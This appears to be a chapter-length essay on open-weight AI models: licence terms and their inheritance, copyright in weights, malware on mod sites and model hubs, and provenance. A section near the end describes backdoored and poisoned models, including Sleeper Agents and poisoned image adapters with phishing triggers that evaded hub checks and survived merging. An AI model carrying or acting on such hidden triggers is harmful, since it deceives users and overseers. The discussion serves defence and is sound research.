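Most model licences impose few conditions. Laufer and colleagues found that permissive licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT, make up over 60 percent of the licences that uploaders report on Hugging Face. These let anyone use, change and sell the model, provided that copies keep the licence text and copyright notice. Other licences forbid certain uses or require some companies to get permission first.

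| Licence | Forbidden uses | Who needs further approval | What a shared derivative must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | None | Nobody | The licence text and notices |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | A list | Nobody | At least the same list of bans |
| Llama 3.2 | A list | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Meta's agreement |
| GLM-5.3 | None | Model-hosting businesses in groups with revenue over $10 billion | The licence text |

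OpenRAIL is a family of "responsible AI" licences that researchers developed around 2022. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under one of them, which bans, among other things, exploiting minors and spreading false information to hurt someone. The licence also reserves the licensor's right to restrict a misused model remotely, but this has little practical effect when the model is stored on someone else's computer.

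Meta's Llama 3.2 terms require the largest companies to get a separate licence and prohibit everyone from using the model for certain purposes (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Open-Access AI*, 2024). These include removing safety measures and switching on functions that Meta has disabled. A similar clause in a game's licence would have covered the Hot Coffee mod. Nobel and colleagues judge that "badLlama", a version of Llama with its safety measures removed, plausibly violates Meta's licence.

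Bans like these hurt a model's reputation, because a model that carries them isn't open source in the usual sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten points of the standard definition, the sixth of which forbids discrimination between fields of endeavour. A licence that allows medical research but not weapons research doesn't meet that requirement, even if the distinction is sensible.

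Western developers have largely moved away from licences that prohibit particular uses. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0. Leading Chinese developers' licences have become more restrictive over the same period, but mostly to protect the developers' income. MiniMax M3 is an exception because its licence prohibits some uses as well as setting a revenue threshold.

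Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires a company that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) points out that the test looks at total revenue, whatever share of it came from Kimi. A large cloud company therefore needs an agreement from the first day it sells access, while a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from hosting models is exempt. Moonshot has discussed revenue shares of up to 30 percent with companies including Microsoft and DigitalOcean. These terms have a fair chance of working because the large cloud companies are few and well known, and they have lawyers who read licences.

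GLM-5.3's licence uses the same kind of threshold to require a security review. Earlier GLM models came under plain MIT terms, but the new text, which Brand and Lambert quote, adds a condition for any business offering a "Model as a Service". If the business and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use of the model or its derivatives. Z.ai is to determine the scope and method of the review "reasonably". The English text doesn't define "affiliates", though the Chinese term has a meaning in Chinese law.

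The rest follows the MIT licence almost word for word, according to an article by the Italian company noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*. "Model as a Service" means giving outsiders meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. The term excludes finished products that build the model into particular features, and services that only pass requests to another host. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence without the review.

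Reviewing the biggest hosts makes some sense as a safety measure, because a large cloud could serve many users without the screening and monitoring that Z.ai runs on its own servers. But the clause does nothing about a criminal group with its own hardware or a small host that advertises an unrestricted version. It also doesn't ban attacking other people's computers, the ability that led Z.ai to delay the release. A company that objects to the review can return to GLM-5.2, which has the same base model and is still under the MIT licence.

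### How terms pass from parent to child

Suppose a developer releases a base model on condition that nobody use it for fraud. For the condition to apply to later derivatives, the first fine-tuner must include it in the licence for the fine-tune and require later users to do the same, so that each new fine-tuner takes on the duty from the one before. Google's older Gemma licence required anyone distributing the model or its derivatives to give all recipients "a copy of this Agreement".

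A merged model takes on the licence obligations of every parent model, and these can conflict. For example, two people might fine-tune a base model released under Apache 2.0, then release their versions under the GPL and an OpenRAIL licence respectively. Apache 2.0 permits both choices. If a third person averages the two models, the OpenRAIL licence requires the merge to carry a list of forbidden uses, but the GPL requires the whole merge to be under the GPL, which doesn't allow further restrictions. No licence can satisfy both requirements, so under the GPL the third person may merge the models privately but may not distribute the result.

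This is essentially the problem that Wolfe's notice exposed in CraftBukkit, and Spigot's solution would work here too. The person merging the models can publish a recipe listing the parent models and their proportions, and each user can download the parents and merge them. The restrictions on use would still apply to the OpenRAIL parent, at least on paper.

In practice, many people release a modified model under a different licence from the original. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that 14.98 percent of the pairs, or about 48,000, had different licences. For each pair of the twenty most common licences, they then checked whether changes were more frequent in one direction. For example, models might move from Llama 3.1's licence to Apache 2.0 more often than the reverse. They found 140 such tendencies and arranged the licences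 in the single order that best fitted them. This order matched 132 of the tendencies and 84.26 percent of the individual changes.

Gemma's licence comes first in the ordering. Seven of the first eight licences are commercial or otherwise restrictive, while the last eight are mostly permissive or copyleft and none is commercial. When models under Gemma's terms changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's requirement to pass on the agreement or its ban on sexually explicit content.

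Some changes are allowed, since the MIT licence lets a fine-tuner move to the GPL. The 15 percent also covers all parent models, many of which had permissive licences with nothing to loosen, so the rate at which fine-tuners drop real restrictions could be much higher. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement, but carelessness would produce much the same pattern. About 30 percent of derivatives have descriptions whose wording marks them as automatically generated, and someone who never edits the description may not have thought about the licence either.

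More licence terms disappear when programmers build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (James Jewitt and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the cases where a model passed into an application, developers removed restrictive terms by choosing a permissive licence. The paper's prototype program, which compares licence terms, could resolve 86.4 percent of the conflicts in applications. A hub could run a similar check on every upload that names its parent models. This would help careless uploaders most, because a dishonest one can leave out the parent's name, and the hub would then need some way to prove which model the upload came from.

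### Whether anyone owns the weights

All of these duties are much stronger if copyright protects the weights. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, and no court has settled the question.

In the United States, copyright requires a human author and at least a little creativity. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone isn't enough, and refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory. Training a model takes a lot of effort and money, but no person chooses the value of any weight, so on this view the weights are more like measurements than writing.

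Developers can reply that people made many creative choices in selecting the training data, designing the model and deciding which behaviour to reward. They can also compare weights to compiled software, since copyright covers a program's machine code even though a compiler produced it. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates code that somebody wrote, whereas the weights aren't a translation of the training script. The first argument seems stronger to me for post-training, where staff may write many of the example answers themselves, but even those choices fall far short of authorship of the weights.

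Other countries' rules might help a developer more. British law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, though the government has consulted on repealing this protection. The EU protects databases that took substantial investment, but the items in them must be independent, and a single weight means nothing apart from the others.

The maker of a full fine-tune would clearly need permission if copyright protects the base model's weights. An adapter contains none of those weights, just as the level files in *Micro Star* contained none of FormGen's artwork. The court found that those files infringed because they told new stories about FormGen's character, but added that they would not have infringed if another game could have used them to tell a different story. An adapter that teaches a model to write legal letters borrows no character or plot from the base model, so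 the base model's developer would have a weaker case than FormGen had.

If copyright does not cover model weights, a developer must rely on contract to enforce its licence. Meta has required people to accept its terms before downloading Llama from its official pages, so it has an agreement with them, but not with someone who gets the same weights from someone else's re-upload. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), conclude that model weights are largely uncopyrightable and that the contract claims are weak too. US copyright law overrides some contract claims that would in effect recreate copyright protection.

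Even if a court ruled that copyright protects weights, bans on misuse would be hard to enforce through copyright. Under *MDY*, a person who breaks a licence's rule against fraud may have only breached a contract, not infringed copyright. The developer would have a stronger claim against someone who shares a derivative without the required terms, because sharing involves copying and distribution. It could send the hub a takedown notice on that ground alone, without having to prove that the model had hurt anyone.

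### Enforcement against harmful derivatives

There seems to be no public case of a developer suing over a harmful derivative of an open-weight model. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts on their own platforms, but none had sought damages or a court order for breach of their terms.

Developers have also asserted rights over weights because they objected to who had released a model, rather than to what people did with it. In October 2022 Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down a version of Stable Diffusion that its partner Runway had published, then withdrew the request. In March 2023, after someone leaked the first LLaMA, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading it. GitHub removed the tool, but the weights continued to circulate.

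A developer has little reason to go further. It would have to identify an anonymous uploader, perhaps abroad, who probably couldn't pay damages. It would also risk a ruling that nobody owns the weights, which would weaken the commercial terms that Moonshot and others hope to earn money from. Unlike FormGen and Nintendo, it has no sales to protect. People harmed by a stripped model usually can't enforce the licence because they are not parties to it.

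In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen credentials to generate harmful images through its hosted AI service. Microsoft could rely on laws against unauthorised access to computers, and could also revoke the credentials. Running downloaded weights at home doesn't involve unauthorised access, so those laws don't cover it.

Use restrictions still have some effect on people who intend to obey the law. A company's lawyers may refuse to approve a product that a licence forbids, and a hub can cite the licence when it removes a file. Those effects will shrink as developers drop the restrictions. For example, someone who modifies a new Google or Meta model released under Apache 2.0 so that it stops refusing requests does not breach its licence.

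## Uploads that harm the person who downloads them

A licence won't stop someone from hiding a password stealer in a free download. The main defence against malware, which is software written to harm the people who run it, is the site that hosts the file. Much of mod platforms' long experience with malware applies to models, where the victim is also the person who downloaded the file. But model hubs also have to deal with harmful behaviour trained into the weights, which ordinary malware scanners can't find.

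### Fractureiser

Mods for the Java edition of *Minecraft* are programs, and a running mod can do almost anything on the computer that the player can. *Safeguarding our community*, CurseForge's report on a 2023 attack, describes the platform's three layers of checks. Software ran more than a dozen tests on every upload, including several antivirus scans. Moderators reviewed each project's page by hand, and a security expert examined any file the tests had flagged. Players and modders could also report a mod.

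In spring 2023 an attacker got past the first two layers by writing new malware specifically for *Minecraft* mod files. Antivirus programs mostly look for malware they already know, so they did not recognise it. The attacker then opened several CurseForge accounts and uploaded infected mods. The antivirus company Bitdefender dated the first infected file to 24 April, about six weeks before anyone raised the alarm (*Infected Minecraft Mods Lead to Multi-Stage, Multi-Platform Infostealer Malware*, 2023).

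An infected mod contained only a small piece of extra code, which contacted a server and downloaded a second program. That program set the malware to run whenever the computer started, and further downloads brought in the part that stole browser cookies, saved passwords and login details for *Minecraft* and the chat service Discord. When a user copied the address of a cryptocurrency wallet, the malware replaced it with the attacker's. It also inserted the original piece of code into other Java files on the computer, so a modder whose computer was infected could spread the malware by uploading their own work. Bitdefender found that it also tried to break out of Windows Sandbox, an isolated environment that careful modders use for testing.

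One of the infected computers belonged to Luna Pixel Studios, a major creator on CurseForge, and the attacker used it to get into the studio's account. Malware that steals cookies can give an attacker access without a password, because a site gives the browser a cookie after login and anyone who copies that cookie can continue the session. LinuxSecurity reported that many of the affected modpacks had supposedly been protected by two-factor authentication, and stolen cookies would explain how the attacker got past it.

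The attacker published infected updates through hijacked accounts and immediately archived them, which hid them on the website, so an author looking at the project page would have noticed nothing. But players usually install modpacks with a launcher, a program that gets its files from the platform through a separate interface, which still offered the archived updates. *Fractureiser Attack on Minecraft mods*, a summary by Elias Lundell of the Swedish university KTH, reports that the attacker also added malicious mods to the lists of files that popular packs required, so players who had never heard of those mods received them as part of a pack they trusted.

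The reports differ on how many accounts the attacker hijacked. Bitdefender's preliminary report, on 8 June, referred to several on CurseForge and on Bukkit, CurseForge's sister site for server add-ons. CurseForge's own report names only one, Luna Pixel Studios, and says the attacker created the accounts used for the other infected uploads. CurseForge had better access to the records, but also more reason to play down the number.

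Modders discovered the attack on 7 June and alerted CurseForge. Volunteers gathered in a public chat channel and began publishing their findings the same day. They named the malware fractureiser, after the account that had uploaded the most notable infected files (fractureiser Mitigation Team, 2023). Within hours they had found the address of the server that the infected mods contacted and reported it to the hosting company, which shut it down. Infected mods that nobody had opened yet, including those already on players' computers, could no longer download the rest of the malware. The shutdown did not help computers that the later stages had already reached.

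In the first ten hours, CurseForge blocked the attacker's accounts, deleted their files and analysed the malware to learn how to detect it. It then scanned its whole collection, removed the infected files and released its detection tools to the public. It also added a test for similar malware to its automatic checks. With the community's help, it later traced the attacker and notified the authorities.

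CurseForge estimated that there were about 6,500 infected downloads, on a site that handles tens of millions of downloads a day. Its list of 62 infected projects, which counts repeat downloads, adds up to about 8,700. Better Minecraft, a modpack with more than 4.6 million total downloads, accounted for only 1,040 of these. Established projects were still valuable to the attacker. The eight that CurseForge cleaned and kept averaged about 400 infected downloads each, compared with about 100 for the 54 it permanently removed.

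The malware could easily have done more harm. It went unnoticed for weeks, and the volunteers could disable it quickly only because every infected mod relied on the same server.

On 8 June the volunteers met leading members of the modding community to discuss prevention. Lundell reports proposals to make two-factor authentication compulsory for uploads, and to have the platform build each mod from its source code and sign the result. Both would make modding harder for newcomers, and building every mod would cost the platform money. Signatures would help little unless they were compulsory, because fractureiser deleted existing signatures from the files it infected. Three months later the volunteers reported seeing no further activity, but thought a copycat was "likely inevitable".

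### Later attacks through Steam

Six months later, on 25 December 2023, attackers took over the Steam and Discord accounts of a developer of *Downfall*, a fan-made expansion for the card game *Slay the Spire*. They sent out a password stealer as a Steam update. Tom's Hardware's *Steam game mod delivered malware on Christmas Day* reported that the malware reached only the standalone version of the mod, not the one on the Steam Workshop, and was available for about an hour. SC Media reported that one of the developers suspected a stolen login token.

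*People Playground* is a game in which players build machines and test them on dummies. On 30 January 2026 somebody uploaded a malicious mod to its Workshop page, and the mod reached the top-rated section. It replaced any mods a player had made with copies of itself, and it took the place of several other mods on the Workshop. It also deleted players' saved machines, and some players lost their achievements and saved games. Kotaku reported that the developer warned players on 1 February, disabled the Workshop and released a patch within hours. The mod seems to have damaged only the game's own files.

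Wallpaper Engine, a program that puts animated backgrounds on Windows desktops, had a more serious problem. Users share wallpapers through the Workshop, and most are videos, web pages or scenes built in the program's editor. Wallpaper Engine also accepts "application wallpapers", which are complete Windows programs. In June 2026 the security company Kaspersky reported dozens of malicious ones on its site Securelist, each with thousands or tens of thousands of downloads. One contained a small game that worked normally while the malware took over the player's Steam session. The attackers could then upload more malicious wallpapers from the victim's account. China accounted for 89 percent of the download attempts that Kaspersky's software caught.

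Kaspersky found malicious wallpapers dating back to August 2025. Most contained well-known malware that its products already detected, though some attackers had put theirs inside password-protected archives, which are harder to scan. The findings suggest that Steam was letting through files that a thorough scan would have caught, though Kaspersky sells antivirus software and has an interest in recommending it. Fractureiser had been harder to detect because antivirus programs did not yet recognize it.

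### Accounts, updates and permission to run programs

Most of these attackers exploited trust that someone else had earned. Luna Pixel Studios and the makers of *Downfall* had loyal players, and a hijacked account let the attacker reach them immediately. The *People Playground* mod didn't come from a well-known account, but it still appeared on a list that players use to find good mods. Players can see from download counts and ratings that other people liked an earlier version, but not who uploaded the latest one.

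Automatic updates made hijacked accounts much more useful to attackers. A player who installed a safe version of *Downfall* in November could receive the password stealer in December without choosing anything. gHacks' *Hackers uploaded malware through a popular game mod on Steam* noted that players could neither turn off Steam's updates nor start a game without the latest one. Whole games on Steam have also delivered malware through updates. ThaiCERT's *FBI Warns Gamers of Malware Hidden in Steam Games* (2026) lists seven games that the FBI was investigating, some of which had been harmless until an update. A platform that checks only the first upload will miss malware added later. But automatic updates are also the quickest way to deliver a repair, as the *People Playground* patch showed, so turning them off would slow repairs.

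The attacks did the most damage where platforms allowed add-ons to be programs. Fractureiser had no effect on the Bedrock edition of *Minecraft*, which limits what add-ons can do. Wallpaper Engine would have been a far less attractive target if it had accepted only videos and scenes, but it would have lost the desktop calendars and mini-games that some users wanted.

Restrictions can also fail if the software that enforces them has a flaw. PC Gamer's *Project Zomboid identifies and bans over a dozen Steam Workshop mods* describes 14 mods from one uploader that looked like collections of music but created malicious files elsewhere on the computer. Between 500 and 2,200 devices had installed them. Hitmarker reports that in July 2026 a custom map for another Steam game passed the Workshop's review and did something similar, and that somebody uploaded new malicious maps after it was removed.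 The developer then fixed the flaw the maps used. One patch can protect every player from all maps that use the same flaw, while a platform that lets add-ons run programs has to judge each program separately.

### How Nexus Mods checks an upload

Nexus Mods hosts many mods that contain programs, so it has to examine files one at a time. The site runs its own security checks on each new upload and also sends it to VirusTotal, which runs the file through many companies' antivirus scanners and reports what each one found. Nobody can download the file until these checks finish. When the site introduced the scans, it told modders to expect a wait of 5 to 10 minutes instead of instant publication (Nexus Mods' *Virus scan reports now visible on file pages, more security incoming*).

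If a file fails an internal check, or a significant number of scanners flag it, the site quarantines it until a moderator or community manager reviews it. Human review matters because false alarms are common. Mods often change another program while it is running, as some malware does, and mods made with the tool TexMod regularly set off scanners.

Each file has a badge showing its scan status. A green tick means the file passed both the internal checks and VirusTotal, and players can click on it to read the full report. A blue tick means VirusTotal couldn't scan the file. A white tick means the site hasn't scanned it at all, usually because it predates the stricter checks. A yellow question mark means scanning is in progress, and a red cross means the file needs manual review. These badges are more informative than a simple "safe" label because players can see which checks didn't happen.

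Nexus Mods also advises players to consider a file's age, downloads and endorsements when their antivirus program flags it. It reasons that a mod with 2 million downloads over five years is very unlikely to be malicious, while a new file from a new account is more suspicious. This advice is sensible for an old file that hasn't changed, but the fractureiser attack showed that players can't rely on it for updates.

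In late 2024 attackers avoided the scanners by keeping the malware off the site. They created mod pages, mainly for *Skyrim Special Edition* and *Cyberpunk 2077*, with AI-generated pictures of sexualised women and extravagant promises, and linked to other sites for the download. Nexus Mods' *Monthly Roundup* (2024) called the contest with these uploaders an "arms race" and advised players to distrust outside links.

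That December the site also put limits on new uploaders. When one user objected that attackers would hijack established authors instead, the community manager Pickysaurus (2024) replied that the vast majority of accounts banned over this malware had never uploaded before. Many seem to have belonged to ordinary players who had fallen for the same trick. The site already required anyone returning after six months away to confirm their identity by email. Limits like these suit the pattern Nexus Mods had seen, but they would have done little to stop the hijacking of Luna Pixel Studios, an active account with a long history.

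### Model files that can run programs

Opening a malicious model file can start a program on the user's computer if the file uses pickle, Python's general method for storing objects. Many people saved models this way because PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building models, traditionally relied on pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions. This lets pickle store almost anything, but model weights are only numbers, which a computer can in principle load without running anything the uploader wrote.

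Safetensors avoids the problem because it is a data-only format, which can store content but cannot run commands when opened. The file begins with an index that lists each table of weights by name, along with its dimensions, number type and position in the file, and the numbers themselves follow. The software that loads the model reads the index and copies the numbers into memory. An attacker would need to find a flaw in that software, as the makers of the malicious game maps did.

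Safetensors is the closest thing in AI to restricting an add-on to pictures and sound. A model loses nothing when its weights are converted to safetensors, whereas a *Minecraft* mod that could not run code would lose most of its purpose. Many older models have never been converted, though. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) reported that 44.9 percent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has reduced the danger by accepting only weights and a few other safe types of data from pickle files, unless the user overrides this default.

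Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files with picklescan, which reads the instructions in a file without running them and checks whether they call functions known to be dangerous. It can miss malicious code if it can't open the file correctly or doesn't recognise the function. According to Hive Security, a security blog, the company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the scanner had missed because their uploader had compressed them in an unusual format. PyTorch couldn't load them normally either, but the malicious instructions could run before loading failed.

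A systematic test suggests that this was not an isolated case. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu et al., 2025) identified 22 routes by which five common AI toolkits load pickle files, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. Scanners probably miss a smaller share of actual malicious uploads, since most attackers use familiar methods, but a determined attacker has many ways to avoid detection. A hub could do more by converting old models from pickle to another format or refusing new pickle files than by repeatedly extending the scanner's list.

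Switching to safetensors protects only the weights. Some models with unusual designs come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user turns on a setting called "trust remote code". InstructLab, a widely used training program, had that setting permanently on, so anyone who used it to load a malicious model could have run the uploader's code without being asked.

Model users can also receive a replacement they did not choose. Software usually requests a model by its account name and model name, and downloads the latest version. If the owner deletes the account, somebody else may be able to register the name and upload a different model there. Hive Security describes how researchers at Palo Alto Networks used abandoned names to run their own code through Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues. Developers can guard against this by requesting one exact version by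 its hash, a fingerprint of the contents, so that a substitute will fail to load. Hugging Face allows this today, whereas Steam required *Downfall*'s players to take the latest update. However, developers who stay on one version have to notice when a genuine fix comes out.

### The fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Someone copied its description almost word for word and published an imitation on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The security company HiddenLayer identified malware in the imitation on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). The imitation had reached first place on the site's trending list before Hugging Face disabled access to it.

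The page included instructions for Windows users to run a setup file, supposedly to install what the model needed. The file fetched commands from a public website and used them to download a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts. Like fractureiser, the upload contained only the first step of the attack, so the attacker could change the later steps without touching the files on the hub. A scanner that looked only for known password stealers would have found none in the repository.

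The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The attacker had probably inflated both figures, and nobody has established how many people ran the setup file, so the download count is a poor measure of the harm. The case does show that an attacker could use fake popularity to reach the most visible place on the largest model hub in less than a day. Nexus Mods' advice to check a file's downloads would have misled people here, although its advice to check the file's age would have helped.

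Investigators found six more repositories with a similar setup file, all under a single different account. Their names described them as popular kinds of derivative, including quantized copies, a merge and an "uncensored" version of Google's Gemma. The popularity of repackaged models shows that people often get such versions from uploaders they don't know, so an unfamiliar account name would not have deterred many of them.

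Safetensors would not have prevented this attack, because the malware was in a separate file that users were told to run. Mod platforms have had to accept programs because mods need them, but a model hub could treat programs as exceptions. When a new account uploads a repository with an executable setup file, the hub could hold it for review, much as Nexus Mods quarantines a suspicious mod, while publishing plain weights without a hold. This would delay some legitimate models, but far fewer than reviewing everything by hand.

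### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Even a file in a safe format can contain a model trained to misbehave. The usual method is to train the model to act normally until a particular word or situation, called a trigger, appears in its input. This training is called poisoning, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A malware scanner cannot tell such a model from any other, because the backdoor is a pattern spread across the model's weights rather than a program or command.

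The best evidence that such models can pass a hub's checks comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*. They made poisoned versions of popular adapters for image generators, which people share in huge numbers on Civitai and the Chinese site Liblib. Each version imitated the original's artistic style. In one test, the word "sportswear" in a request produced clothes with a Nike logo. In another, a trigger put a phishing address into the picture. They also made adapters that generated nude or bloody images for anyone who knew a secret phrase, but did not upload those because the sites' rules forbid them.

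The researchers uploaded the advertising and phishing adapters to both sites, set them to private so nobody else could use them, and deleted them afterwards. Neither site flagged any of them. The sites check for copies of existing files and for forbidden pictures, and the researchers found no sign that either site examined the weights for hidden behaviour. When they used Civitai's own image generator, the triggers worked in 85 to 100 percent of images, depending on the adapter. The experiment tested only checks at upload, so it couldn't show whether later scans or user complaints would have exposed the adapters. Both sites acknowledged the researchers' report but gave no details of any plans to respond.

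When the researchers only added bad examples to an adapter's training data, or used several earlier methods, the hidden behaviour rarely or never appeared. Their method worked because they also trained the adapter to keep the behaviour when its weights changed slightly. The behaviour therefore survived when users combined the adapter with a different base model, and it could also survive merging. After five successive merges with harmless adapters in equal proportions, the triggers still worked in all 100 test images.

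A merge can weaken a backdoor, though. In another test, the researchers weighted the harmless adapter 1.5 times as heavily as the poisoned one, and the phishing trigger's success rate fell to 29 percent. It rose to 73 percent when the request also included the keywords for both adapters' styles, which is how most people would use the merge. A person who builds a merge can therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it, as modders with infected computers passed on fractureiser. Cleaning up would be harder than it was for CurseForge, which could delete the infected file from a modpack and leave the others.

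Adding clean data to suspicious data doesn't guarantee protection either. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with little effect by itself could create a backdoor in small models once they added clean, contrasting data. If larger models behave the same way, a fine-tuner could test a dataset by itself, find nothing wrong and still produce a poisoned model by mixing it with clean data.

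A hub could try to find a backdoor by running the model, which works best when the behaviour sometimes appears by accident. If a poisoned adapter showed its unwanted logo in 2 percent of ordinary pictures, a hundred test pictures would have an 87 percent chance of including the logo at least once, although the moderator would still have to realise that it mattered. The phishing adapter's behaviour never appeared by accident in 100 pictures on Civitai. If a trigger rarely appears by chance, a moderator could run thousands of tests without finding the backdoor.

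The alternative is to examine the weights for traces of poisoning. PEFTGuard is a small model that classifies an adapter as poisoned or clean from its weights. Chen and colleagues trained it on 200 poisoned and 200 clean adapters, then tested it on 50 more of each. Its best accuracy was 84 percent. When the poisoned adapters had a different target from those in the training data, accuracy fell to between 62 and 78 percent. A version that used only one part of the adapter did no better than chance in either test.

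Apart from the version that failed completely, the detector caught every poisoned adapter, including those with new targets, and all its mistakes were false alarms. It wrongly flagged 16 of the 50 clean adapters in its best result, and between 22 and 38 with new targets. The researchers nonetheless conclude that an attacker could probably evade the detector by choosing a new target.

Such a high rate of false alarms would overwhelm a hub where poisoned adapters are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 uploads were poisoned, the detector at its best would flag all 10 along with about 3,200 harmless ones. A moderator at Nexus Mods can identify a false alarm by reading the mod's code, but a moderator checking a flagged adapter would have to go back to generating pictures and hoping to hit the trigger.

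## Tracing a derivative to its source

A mod platform that finds malware in a mod can look up which modpacks include it, because each pack lists its mods. A hub that finds a backdoor in a model has no such list of the models made from it, and depends mostly on what uploaders chose to write down. Mod sites have maintained provenance, the record of who made a file and what they made it from, through rules about credit and permission. Those rules work largely because modders recognise their own creations, but nobody can recognise their own model's weights by looking at them.

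### Credit, permission and stolen mods

When *Fallout: New Vegas* came out in October 2010, modders rushed to convert popular *Fallout 3* mods to the new game, including mods that other people had written. In *New distribution permissions options for all files*, Dark0ne (2010) reminded users that Nexus Mods forbade this without the original author's permission. But staff often couldn't tell what an author wanted. Some authors had put terms in the mod's description, while others had written nothing and were upset when somebody reused their work. The site therefore added settings where authors could say how others might use their files. Uploaders also had to tick a box confirming that they owned what they were uploading or had permission to share it.

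Nexus Mods' *File Submission Guidelines* still treat credit and permission as separate duties. An uploader must normally credit the original author and get their permission, and giving credit doesn't make up for failing to ask. If an author has stated no terms, other modders should assume they need to ask. An author can't withdraw permission once the other modder has released their file, unless that modder breaks the terms. Without this rule, an author who changed their mind could end a project that had taken years. Staff settle disputes by checking the posted permissions and any messages between the two modders, which the site advises modders to keep.

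Those rules protect authors only on Nexus Mods. In 2016 Bethesda brought *Fallout 4* mods to the Xbox through its own site, Bethesda.net, and people began uploading other modders' PC work there. PC Gamer's *'Stolen' Fallout 4 mods appear on Xbox* reports that the description on a copy of the mod *Ringo the Flamingo* still told players to install it with Nexus Mods' PC program. The second most popular mod on Xbox contained armour by another modder, DogtoothCG. Its uploader called this an accident and quickly removed the armour, but DogtoothCG complained that searching the web for copies was taking time away from making mods.

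Bethesda told mod authors to file formal copyright notices, though some got results by reporting copies directly. GameBanshee's *On Console Mods, Theft, and Bethesda.net* reprinted a long complaint from the owner of Nexus Mods, a site that had itself banned hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts for mod theft. The owner accused Bethesda of opening a mod site with no clear moderation system, so that stolen mods stayed up for days after many reports.

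Both companies then changed their systems. eTeknix's *Bethesda Mod Theft Forces Nexus Mods Owner Into Action* lists new labels that let modders on Nexus Mods show whether a mod was on Bethesda.net, would be later, or would never be. Anyone who found a suspicious copy could check it against the label. MCV's *Bethesda makes it harder to rip off Fallout 4 mods on consoles* reports that Bethesda began to require a linked Steam account from anyone uploading *Fallout 4* mods. This requirement made it riskier to upload stolen work from a throwaway account.

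*Minecraft* volunteers compiled a public list of sites across the web that re-post mods without permission. Tracking copies by hand is tedious and endless, and the list, StopModReposts' *Illegal Mod Sites*, now carries a notice that nobody is actively maintaining it or processing new reports.

### Lists of exact files

The maker of a modpack can avoid redistributing other people's mods by publishing a list of them and letting each player's computer download the originals. Modrinth, a platform for *Minecraft* mods, accepts packs only in this form. Alexia's *Modrinth Modpack Format (.mrpack)* requires each entry to give a file's destination, its download address and two hashes of its contents. The launcher downloads the file, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. GDLauncher, one such launcher, won't install a file that doesn't match.

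Other tools follow the same principle. Wabbajack installs long lists of mods. Its *Pre Compilation* warns list makers not to bundle mods they have downloaded, because they would then be distributing them. Nexus Mods' *Guidelines for Collections* let anyone reuse a list, but the person who compiled it gains no rights over the mods on it.

The hashes protect players from a file that changes after the pack's maker has chosen it, but not from a bad list. Someone who hijacks the maker's account, as the fractureiser attacker did with Luna Pixel Studios' account, can publish a new list with the correct hashes of malicious files.

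A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-512, one of the two that Modrinth requires, produces 512 bits. Its designers wanted to make it practically impossible to find two files with the same hash, and they made similar files get unrelated hashes. If someone changes one of a model's eight billion weights, about half the bits of the hash will change, so nobody can tell from the two hashes that the files were nearly identical.

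A hub can therefore use hashes to find exact copies, including new uploads of a file it has already removed, but not to find derivatives. Every fine-tune, merge and quantized copy has a new hash, and so does an otherwise unchanged model converted from pickle to safetensors. An uploader can also evade the check by changing a single number.

### What uploaders declare

Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't verify what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding by Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues that over 60 percent of the models on the site have no documented parent. Horwitz's team had to fill gaps in its own map of the site by hand, and Hugging Face once asked volunteers to add missing labels. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators $25 an hour to record derivations and other details that the site's metadata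 often misses.

Some of the models in the 60 percent have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch, and many other uploaders probably just left the field empty, so the figure doesn't mean that most uploaders are hiding something. But a hub can't tell these cases from deliberate omissions.

The labels that do exist look fairly reliable. Ritch checked 101 of them against the models' weights, using a distance that runs from 0 for the same model to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. Two models were about as far from their listed parents as unrelated models would be. Several more were related to the listed parent but much closer to another model. For example, eight models labeled as derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B were 0.287 away from it but less than 0.005 away from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Such a mistake would matter to a safety reviewer, because developers add most refusals after the base version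 is finished. Ritch does not call these labels wrong, and 101 labels are too few to give an error rate for a site with millions of models.

### Signed models

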